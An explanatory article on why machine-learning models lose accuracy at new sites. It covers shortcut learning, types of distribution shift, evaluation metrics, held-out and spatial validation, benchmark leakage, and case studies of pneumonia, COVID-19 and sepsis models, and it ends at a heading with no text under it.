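# When models fail at new sites: distribution shift in medicine, remote sensing and ecology

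## What changes when a model moves to a new site

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It arises when people build a model in one place and run it in another. A hospital buys a program for reading chest X-rays that was trained only on X-rays from other hospitals. An aid agency wants to map poverty in a country that has satellite images but no household surveys, using a model fitted to countries that have both. Ecologists put camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras, in a new reserve and want to sort the photographs with last year's species classifier. The model has usually passed its tests before the move, but it may do worse at the new site, sometimes much worse.

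Researchers call a distinct source of data, such as a single hospital, scanner, country, year or camera, a domain. A test is in-distribution if its data come from the training domains and out-of-distribution if they come from domains absent from training.

### Why a random split says little about a new site

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts, as *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes for medical scans. They fit the model on a training set, use a validation set to check during training that it is not just memorising, and score the finished model on a held-out test set. They most often split the examples at random, so the test set contains the same hospitals, scanners or cameras as the training set, in roughly the same proportions. A good score shows that the model works on new examples from the same sources, which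 is a minimum requirement, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform at a hospital that contributed no images.

In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules would have classified every picture in the original test correctly: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test set drawn at random from the same pictures could not have distinguished between these rules.

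The remedy is to split by domain and keep whole sites out of training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, did this for camera traps: they trained on photographs from more than 200 cameras and tested on photographs from other cameras. Medical statisticians draw the same line in other words. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a test on the development population internal validation and a test on people from another place, time or setting external validation. (Neither has anything to do with the "validation set" above, which is a regular source of confusion between the two professions.)

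In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) evaluated models using 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and clinical notes. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.87 on held-out patients from the source of the training data and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. Repeating the random split between training and test data, as in cross-validation, would not have exposed this gap, because the quirks of the source are spread evenly through its data.

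### Shortcuts

The position rule in the star-and-moon experiment is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not at the new site. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that recognise cows well on grass but badly on a beach, because they rely on the grass. A hospital's own marker on its X-rays and the fixed background in a camera trap's images can also be shortcuts.

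Ong Ly and colleagues trace shortcuts of this kind to the way hospitals gather data in routine care, so they can arise without anyone being careless. Different wards see different proportions of sick patients and use different machines and settings, so the traces a machine leaves in the data become a clue to the diagnosis. To estimate how much a model could gain from such clues, the team shuffled the pixels of every image, the time points of every recording and the letters of every note, then trained new models on the scrambled data. Shuffling removed the anatomy from the images but kept overall statistics, such as the number of dark pixels. The models still averaged an AUC of 0.73 on scrambled data from their own source, but 0.52, which is close to guessing, on scrambled data from other sources.

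Part of that 0.73 reflects real signal, because fluid in a lung whitens an X-ray and overall brightness therefore carries some diagnostic information. But brightness is useful at the original site and almost useless elsewhere, so it is a poor basis for a model that will be used at other sites.

More data does not reliably fix this. Geirhos and colleagues observed in 2020 that very large datasets still contained many shortcuts, and a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argues that models may exploit such artefacts more efficiently as their capacity grows. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the mechanism, since extra X-rays from the same wards and machines would reinforce the false clue.

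### Four things that can change

A model takes an input *x*, such as an image, and tries to predict the correct answer *y*. A new site can differ from the old one in the inputs, in how common each class is, in how people assign the labels, and in what a given input implies about the answer.

**The inputs can change.** A new scanner gives the same organ a different contrast. A satellite with a different sensor records the same field in different colours. A camera trap in another valley has different light, vegetation and viewing angle. The people or places being imaged may also differ, for instance in age. Castro and colleagues call a change of instrument acquisition shift and a change in the patient population population shift. The distinction matters because population shift can be fairly harmless. If the relation between image and answer holds everywhere and the model has captured it, the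 model remains valid for a new mix of patients, as long as the training data covered the range found at the new site. There is no reason to expect the model to remain valid for patients unlike any in the training set.

Some classes may be more or less common at a new site. Disease is rarer in a screening programme than in a specialist clinic. A land-use model that moves from a heavily built-up region to a rural one will have fewer shopping malls and more farms to classify, and an animal that appears often at one camera may rarely appear at another. When only the class frequencies change, and the cases within each class look the same as before, the change is called prevalence shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the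 company iCAD. The iCAD figure surely reflects how the cases were collected rather than how often breast masses are cancerous, but it will still affect a model's scores.

**How people assign the labels.** Castro and colleagues point out that centres in one international project may use slightly different grading scales, or employ trainees where others employ senior radiologists. Similar differences could arise outside medicine. Two mapping teams may disagree on whether a half-built estate counts as housing, and two wildlife projects may disagree on whether to label a blurred flank as a deer or as "unidentifiable". The same image then has a different label at each site, and part of any apparent loss in performance comes from these differences in labelling. Castro and colleagues see no clear algorithmic solution, so someone may have to reconcile the labels or redo them.

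**What an input implies about the answer.** The same input can imply a different answer at a new site, even when the labels are correct. *Toward universal representations of the living* outlines a hospital early-warning system that uses the laboratory tests staff order and how closely they monitor a patient. An order for a certain test is a warning sign where doctors order it only when they are worried, but it carries no information in a hospital that runs the test on everybody. Similarly, a metal roof might indicate a prosperous household in one country and an ordinary one in a neighboring country, and a spotted cat that could only be one species in the first reserve might be either of two in the second.

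A change in labelling and a change in the world both appear as a change in P(*y*|*x*), the probability of an answer given an input. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) classes both changed diagnostic criteria and changed outcome definitions as concept shift. It ranks concept shift as the most severe type because the rule that the model learned is no longer right. Distinguishing a change in labelling from a change in the world is still useful to a deployer, because relabelling repairs only the first. A change in class frequency also alters P(*y*|*x*) as a matter of arithmetic, so the fourth change means the difference that remains after allowing for class frequencies.

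Moving a model to a new site tends to bring several changes at once. In the skin-condition data behind *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), the training images came from clinics in the United States and the out-of-distribution images from Australia and New Zealand, so equipment, population, season and disease frequency all differed. It is worth separating these changes because each needs its own correction, and the wrong correction can do harm. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn that a new scanner can shift a model's outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease frequency would. An engineer who mistakes the scanner's effect for such a rise and adjusts the outputs to match may leave the probabilities far worse than before.

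### Scoring a model

Most of the measures can be illustrated with one example, ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and counted a woman as high risk if the model gave her a probability of 10% or more. Of the 578 women in the high-risk group, 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 women below that threshold, 20 had cancer.

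Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (296 of 460, or 64%). Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are real (414 of 578, or 72%). Van Calster and colleagues consider precision more clinically relevant than sensitivity because it starts from the model's output, which the doctor has, rather than from a diagnosis that nobody has yet when the model runs.

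Unlike these three measures, AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. For ADNEX it was 0.91. But AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cases, not on whether the probabilities are right. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, for example, about 30% should turn out to have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the number of women with cancer was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

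Wildlife researchers often report macro F1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and the macro version averages it over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Koh and colleagues chose it for their 182 animal classes because rare and endangered species matter most to monitor, and a plain average over photographs would mostly reflect the common species. Van Calster and colleagues, however, judge F1 the worst of the 32 measures they reviewed for medical use, partly because it ignores true negatives, and correctly identifying healthy people matters in medicine. Both positions seem right for their own field. Any single average can also hide poor performance on one class, so *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, advises also reporting each class separately.

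### The same model at 20% and at 2%

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that both stay exactly there after a move. At the first site 20% of cases are positive, at the second 2%. Out of 1,000 cases at each:

| | 20% positive | 2% positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive cases | 200 | 20 |
| Positive cases flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Negative cases | 800 | 980 |
| Negative cases flagged | 80 | 98 |
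| Precision | 180 of 260 = 69% | 18 of 116 = 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

In general, with prevalence *p*,

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The same model is less useful at the second site, where staff see more than five false alarms for every real case, compared with fewer than one for every two real cases at the first. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm or work a false alarm causes. The 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer properly treated, and by that standard the second site would still benefit from the model. But a ranger who has to walk for a day to check each alert might reasonably switch it off.

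The model's predicted probabilities also become wrong. Under pure prevalence shift, Bayes' rule corrects them by multiplying the odds of every prediction by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, here (2/98) / (20/80), or about 0.08. A case whose correct probability was 50% at the first site has a correct probability of about 7.5% at the second, but an unadjusted model will still output 50%.

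Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks. They tested models on class-balanced data, then removed images from some classes in a second test set until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. As the imbalance grew, calibration worsened and decision thresholds tuned on the balanced data became unsuitable. Without recalibration, F1 changed by as much as 0.46. AUC does not depend on prevalence, so a supplier could truthfully quote one AUC for both sites in the table. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new class frequencies largely corrected the probabilities without new labelled images, but this was close to a best case because the team changed only the frequencies. The fixed 90% in the table is a similar simplification, since a clinic with fewer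 sick patients may also have milder and less obvious disease, which would lower sensitivity.

### The order of work

The best first step in moving a model is to measure the loss on domains kept out of training, which shows how large the problem is. The next is to read about the failures already documented in the field, which takes less work than rediscovering them. Anyone who can still retrain the model then chooses a training method. If performance drops all the same, the deployer needs to find out which of the four changes is responsible before attempting a repair. A specific suspicion, such as reliance on a hospital marker, can be checked with a stress test, which uses data chosen or altered to expose that weakness. Validation at several sites then gives an idea of how widely performance varies from place to place. The last step is a test on data from the site where the model will work.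 *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* calls for such local checks before any large screening programme adopts a model, and Godau and colleagues consider them indispensable even after their own recalibration.

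## Measuring how much performance a move costs

The performance lost in a move is a reference score, which shows how well a model could have done without the move, minus the score on a test that resembles the move. Developers often spoil the test by letting near-copies of its data into training. The reference score is also unreliable when they take it from the old site, as they often do, because the cases there may be easier.

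### What to hold out

A test should hold out whatever will be new when the model is used. If the model will move to another hospital, the test should hold out whole hospitals. If it will be used on next year's images at the same hospital, the test should hold out the latest dates, and if only the patients will be new, it should hold out patients. Many moves combine several of these changes. Koh and colleagues built a land-use test for satellite images by training on the years 2002 to 2013 and testing on 2016 to 2018. They also kept the locations separate, so no building in the training images reappears in the test images.

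Separating training and test data matters even for an in-distribution test, because real datasets contain many near-duplicates. Camera traps shoot bursts of nearly identical frames. A random split often puts frames from one burst in both the training and test sets, so the model can classify the test frame correctly by matching the scene. Koh and colleagues therefore kept each burst on one side of the split, and drew even their in-distribution test photographs from different days than the training photographs. Pathology has a similar problem. A digitised tissue slide is so large that developers cut it into thousands of small patches, which share a patient, a stain and a scanner. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, cite an earlier experiment in which putting patches from one patient on both sides of the split inflated results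 by up to 41 percentage points.

The measured drop in performance also depends on which sites are held out. On a tumour-detection task in WILDS, models trained on slides from three Dutch hospitals averaged 84.9% accuracy at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth, which Koh and colleagues had picked because its slides looked the most distinctive. Models trained on camera-trap photographs had a macro F1 of 37.4 on one set of 32 unseen cameras and 31.0 on another set of 48, but their accuracy was higher on the second set, at 71.6% compared with 62.7%. The two sets contained different species and different shares of empty photographs. A score from one held-out site doesn't show how widely performance varies, so it is worth reporting each site's score alongside the average.

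### Shared patients in pathology benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues checked how well developers follow these rules for pathology vision-language models, which answer written questions about digitised slides. Most public training sets and benchmarks for these models draw on a single archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Each slide in the archive has a barcode identifying the institution, patient and slide, so matching barcodes reveals any overlap. The team compared eight training sets with four benchmarks.

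The overlap was often severe. The training set of WSI-Bench contained 92.3% of the patients in one benchmark, SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, and all of the patients in another, the test half of WSI-VQA. It also contained 83.1% of the patients in WSI-Bench's own test set. But overlap ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the pair, so the "92.3-100%" in the paper's abstract describes some of the worst pairs. WSI-VQA's own training and test halves shared no patients, though every institution in the test half also appeared in the training half. Shared patients spoil any test of performance on new patients, but shared institutions are a problem only when someone offers the test as evidence about new hospitals, since each hospital leaves recognisable traces in its slides.

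How much the overlap inflates scores is far less certain. The team ran one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA and compared its accuracy on patients from its training data and on other patients. In four groupings of the test items, it did 3 to 8 percentage points better on the patients it had trained on. However, each grouping had only 14 to 58 items from unseen patients, and some items appear in more than one grouping. The largest gap, 7.5 points, comes from the grouping with 14 such items. The model got 9 of them right, and one more correct answer would have almost closed the gap.

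Comparisons across published models also give mixed results. The highest scores come from models with heavy overlap, but on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA one model with 94.3% overlap scored 46.5%, while another with no detected overlap scored 81.2%. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust these benchmarks as evidence about unseen patients, but it does not show how far the scores would fall on a test without overlap.

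A deployer can check for overlap with little effort by asking the supplier for the patient and site identifiers behind the training data and matching them against the test set. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing both overlap figures, with separate scores for seen and unseen cases. Finding no overlap does not prove that the test cases were absent from training, because matching misses relabelled slides and does not cover undisclosed images used to train a pretrained component.

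### How far apart on a map

Nearby places tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. A randomly chosen test pixel therefore usually has very similar pixels in the training set. People who make ecological maps disagree, sometimes sharply, about how to handle this.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the biomass of 1-km pixels from satellite, climate and terrain data. They first used ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data randomly into tenths and tests the model on each tenth after training it on the rest. The model had an R² of 0.53, meaning it explained about half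 of the variation in biomass. The team then grouped the pixels into 44 clusters by location and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14, and the typical error rose from 19% to 26%, barely below the 27.7% error from always guessing the mean. When they removed all training pixels within 100 km of the test pixel, R² was close to zero.

Two checks help explain the original 0.53. A model given only each pixel's coordinates did about as well, and the satellite and environmental data were distinctive enough to locate a pixel to within about 25 km. The predictors revealed where a pixel was, much as a marker on an X-ray reveals which hospital took it, so the model could reproduce the biomass of nearby forest without capturing what makes biomass differ between forests. The usual diagnostic, a search for spatial patterns in the model's errors, revealed no problem.

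Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that this kind of test measures the wrong thing. A map's accuracy is its average error over every pixel, including the many close to a sample plot. Spatial cross-validation tests the model only on pixels far from the remaining training data. It can also remove whole environments from training, which forces the model to extrapolate further than the finished map would require. They would instead estimate accuracy by probability sampling, in which every location has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Some test points will fall next to training points, just as some of the map's pixels do, but random selection makes the estimate unbiased even if neighbouring pixels are alike.

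They supported this with an experiment in which they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth. They drew 500 training cells from the map, fitted a random forest and compared several estimates of its error with its actual error over the whole area. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling layouts. A separate probability sample gave unbiased estimates with little spread. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were spread across the area, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic under all three layouts, most severely when it excluded every training cell within 350 km of the test point.

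The two teams are largely answering different questions. Wadoux and colleagues are right about the accuracy of a finished map, and right that only a probability sample comes with a guarantee. Random cross-validation did hide the failure of Ploton and colleagues' model in remote forest, as they argue. Their plots lay in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and in the Amazon experiment, random cross-validation was too optimistic for that layout.

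Ploton and colleagues' curve of accuracy against distance from the nearest training data is probably the most useful result in either paper for someone moving a model, because they can read off the accuracy at the distance of the intended move. If the new country has no plots, the model will be used only on pixels far from the training data, so much of the objection to testing on remote pixels no longer applies. The best test is a probability sample from the new country, wherever someone can afford to collect one. A probability sample from the old region would not measure how well the model works in the new country.

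A model can still have some skill when it is tested on spatially separate data. In *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon*, the typical error rose from 4.8 trees per square kilometre under ordinary cross-validation to 10.5 under spatial cross-validation, but the model still had an R² of 0.6 in the spatial test. Wadoux and several of his co-authors returned to the problem of clustered data in de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*. Nowosad, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report a consensus that an independent probability sample is ideal, but still no agreement on what to do when there isn't one, as is often the case.

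### A reference score from the new site

A score of 72% at a new site shows whether the model is good enough to use there, but not how much the move cost. The usual reference is the model's score on held-out data from its old sites. That comparison changes two things at once, because the cases at the new site are both unfamiliar to the model and possibly harder for any model. Koh and colleagues argue that the reference should come from the new site's data wherever possible, so that the cases stay the same and only the training differs. They describe five ways of getting a reference score:

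| Comparison | Reference model trained on | Reference score from | What it holds fixed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-to-test | New site | New site | The test cases | Needs about as much labelled data from the new site as the original training set |
| Mixed-to-test | Old and new sites | New site | The test cases | Needs some labelled data from the new site, and one model has to fit both places |
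| Train-to-train | Old sites | Old sites | The model | The old cases may be easier or harder |
| Average | All groups | All groups together, against the worst group | The model | The worst group may be harder for any model |
| Random split | Shuffled data from old and new sites | The same shuffled mix | The size of the training set | The test cases differ, and near-duplicates can inflate the score |

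Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but Koh and colleagues could not use it for any of their ten datasets because they had too little data from the test domains. They used mixed-to-test where they could. Train-to-train is a fair substitute when many domains are split at random, as with their 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras, because neither group should be harder overall. The average comparison is suited to cases where every group appears in training but the model performs much worse on some groups than on others.

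Their wheat data show how much the choice matters. The task is to find the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs, after training on European fields and testing on fields in Australia and North America. Heads that grow close together are hard for any model to tell apart, and planting density varies by region. The train-to-train comparison gave 77.1% accuracy in Europe and 51.2% overseas, a fall of 25.9 points. The team then replaced part of the training set with half of the overseas images, keeping its size constant, and tested both models on the other half. The new model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, so by this measure the shift lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, about half of the apparent loss. Even that figure may be somewhat high, because photographs from the same field session were in both the new training set and the test set.

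The individual sessions separate the two causes more clearly:

- In one session from Saskatoon in Canada, the European model scored 77.1% and the mixed model 78.3%, so there was almost no loss to explain.
- In one from Kansas the scores were 53.2% and 73.5%. These fields were not especially hard once similar images were in the training data.
- One from Arizona went from 17.9% to 48.9%. It suffered badly from the shift, but it was also hard in itself, with strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves.

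The correction can also widen the measured gap. On a set of cell microscopy images, the gap was 6.0 points in the train-to-train comparison and 9.9 in the mixed-to-test comparison. The two differed mainly because the home test set happened to contain slightly more of a difficult cell type.

### An 18-point fall, taken apart

Suppose a model for reading chest X-rays is right 90% of the time at its home hospitals and 72% of the time at a new one. The developer replaces some of the training images with labelled images from the new hospital, retrains, and tests on other patients there. The retrained model scores 80%. Then

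total fall = 90 − 72 = 18 points,

part due to the shift = 80 − 72 = 8 points,

part due to harder cases = 90 − 80 = 10 points.

Training on local data can recover roughly 8 of the 18 lost points. The other 10 would remain even after that training, so recovering them would take another change, such as better images. Attributing all 18 points to the shift would greatly overstate what retraining can achieve.

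This division is approximate. The retrained model has to serve both places and may have had few local images, so 80% could understate what is achievable. If a model trained on plentiful local data reached 84%, the shift would account for 12 points and harder cases for 6. The test set also needs to be large enough, because with 200 X-rays a score of 72% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, nearly as large as the effect being measured. Testing both models on the same X-rays usually helps, because an unusually difficult batch then lowers both scores.

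Distribution shift sometimes explains almost none of a difference in performance. Koh and colleagues found large differences between places and racial groups in how well models predicted whether people stopped by New York police were carrying a weapon. Training specifically on the places or groups where performance was worst did not reduce the differences. They suspect the cause is noisier data, possibly as a result of biased policing, and no choice of training site would fix that.

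### Choosing a model, and luck between runs

Developers train many versions of a model, with different settings and stopping points, and keep the one that does best on a validation set. If that set comes from the training sites, they will favour versions that suit those sites. Koh and colleagues instead chose models using a separate group of sites, not used for training or testing. On the tumour task, this lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2% but raised it at the test hospital from 65.8% to 70.3%, compared with choosing models on data from the training hospitals. For camera traps the gain was about one point of macro F1, and for some other datasets there was none.

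This may not hold everywhere. Koh and colleagues note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on DomainBed, a benchmark with fewer domains that can differ drastically, such as cartoons and photographs. Performance at a held-out site probably predicts performance at the next site well only when both sites differ from the training data in similar ways. The site used to choose a model version cannot also provide the final score, because the chosen version may have won there partly by luck. This is one reason the tumour models scored 84.9% at the hospital used for choosing and 70.3% at the test hospital.

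Results also vary between training runs that use the same data and settings but start from different random numbers. Over ten such runs on the tumour task, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 9 points (6.4 × √2), so if a new training method beats the old one by 5 points in one run each, that is very weak evidence that it is better. Averaging ten runs reduces the uncertainty in a method's mean to about 2 points (6.4 / √10). Results varied less on other datasets, with a standard deviation of 1.3 for camera traps over three runs.

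Koh and colleagues found that some runs did well at both the training hospitals and the test hospital, but that the training and validation data gave no reliable way to identify those runs. An average over ten runs is the right basis for comparing methods, but a hospital will install the model from only one run and needs that model's score.

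## Moving a clinical model to another hospital

Some of the clearest cases of performance falling at a new hospital involve models that read chest X-rays or warn of sepsis. In most of these cases, the developer calculated the model's score correctly, but part of that score came from information that was no use to a doctor elsewhere, such as a clue to which hospital had taken the X-ray or a sign that another doctor already suspected the disease.

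### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had checked whether deep-learning models for radiology work at other hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together, and used Indiana only for testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

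| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model scored lower at the other hospital than at its own. The NIH model's score fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model's fell by 0.085 at NIH. The table also lets us compare each model with one trained at the new site, which is a cleaner comparison, and here the NIH model did worse. It scored 0.107 below the local model at Mount Sinai, while the Mount Sinai model scored only 0.033 below the local model at NIH, which is about the margin of error. Most of the Mount Sinai model's apparent loss therefore seems to come from NIH's X-rays being harder to classify, or from noisier labels there.

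The table's most impressive figure, an AUC of 0.931, is misleading because the model trained on both hospitals beat the single-hospital models only when the test compared patients across hospitals. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, about the same as the single-hospital models. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of NIH ones, so if you pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient usually puts the pair in the right order. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the images, and it had an AUC of 0.861. The rule doesn't help a doctor in one hospital, because it gives all the patients there the same score.

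The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore reflects an inflated starting score more than anything specific to Indiana. Of the three models, the one trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana. But Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885, so the result does not establish that pooling helped.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. With 5% at each hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it scored 0.849 and 0.683. The rise in the pooled score is well established, but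 the decline in Indiana is less certain because there were few cases there.

A network can exploit prevalence in this way only if it can recognise the hospital. A separate network trained to do this correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping it out would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

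The same thing can happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%, so a pneumonia model built and used only at Mount Sinai could have learned to recognize which machine took the image instead of signs of the disease.

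Zech and colleagues could not fully separate the causes of the difference in pneumonia prevalence. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. But the software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports also used a looser standard than the other sites, counting pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

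### COVID-19 models that read markers and shoulders

In the pneumonia data, the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. In many early COVID-19 datasets, the source of an image predicted the diagnosis perfectly, because developers took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models trained on such datasets to find out what they had learned. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2021 (University of Washington, *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, 2021).

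The first dataset imitated the ones developers were using, combining 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers' figures and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second, meant to be a fairer test, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain and published by the same research team. Models trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own dataset and poorly on the other. Taking cases and controls from the same region had not removed the problem, perhaps because the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different years.

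The team tested other explanations for the loss. Network size did not explain it, because simpler models transferred no better. The team also checked whether the Spanish cases were harder to detect, since images in scientific papers probably show more obvious disease than images of everyone with a positive laboratory test. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

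The team then looked for the cues directly, using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a model's output. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs. Because such maps are only suggestive, the team also edited some images. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (an increase of 13.85 in log odds) and cut the positive image's odds by a factor of nearly 300. At most 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds several hundredfold. These edits involved very few images, so they show that the models could rely on such cues but not how often they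 did.

Some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. In images from both new and familiar hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. The difference in patient positioning also appeared in both datasets. If men are more often positive at both sites, for instance, a model that has learned only to recognise men will pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, since half of the performance disappeared in the move and shortcuts may account for some of the rest, but they did not measure how much.

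### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that regularly estimates a patient's sepsis risk from their records. The company released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that version on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only 12% of flagged patients had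 sepsis. These figures imply that for every 1,000 hospitalisations, the model would flag about 180 patients, about 22 of them with sepsis, and miss nearly 50 others who had it.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the discrepancy mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, although billing practices vary between hospitals, and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to the government's and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. The first version of the tool also used antibiotics as an input, so it could be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different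 definition. Part of the fall in AUC therefore reflects a stricter test rather than differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to catch more cases, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This is true, but it does not explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than the two-thirds of septic patients it missed in the study. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan study seems to report the same group as only 7% of the patients with sepsis.

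Across nine hospitals in one network, the first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites AUCs for the first version that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

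### The second version at four health systems

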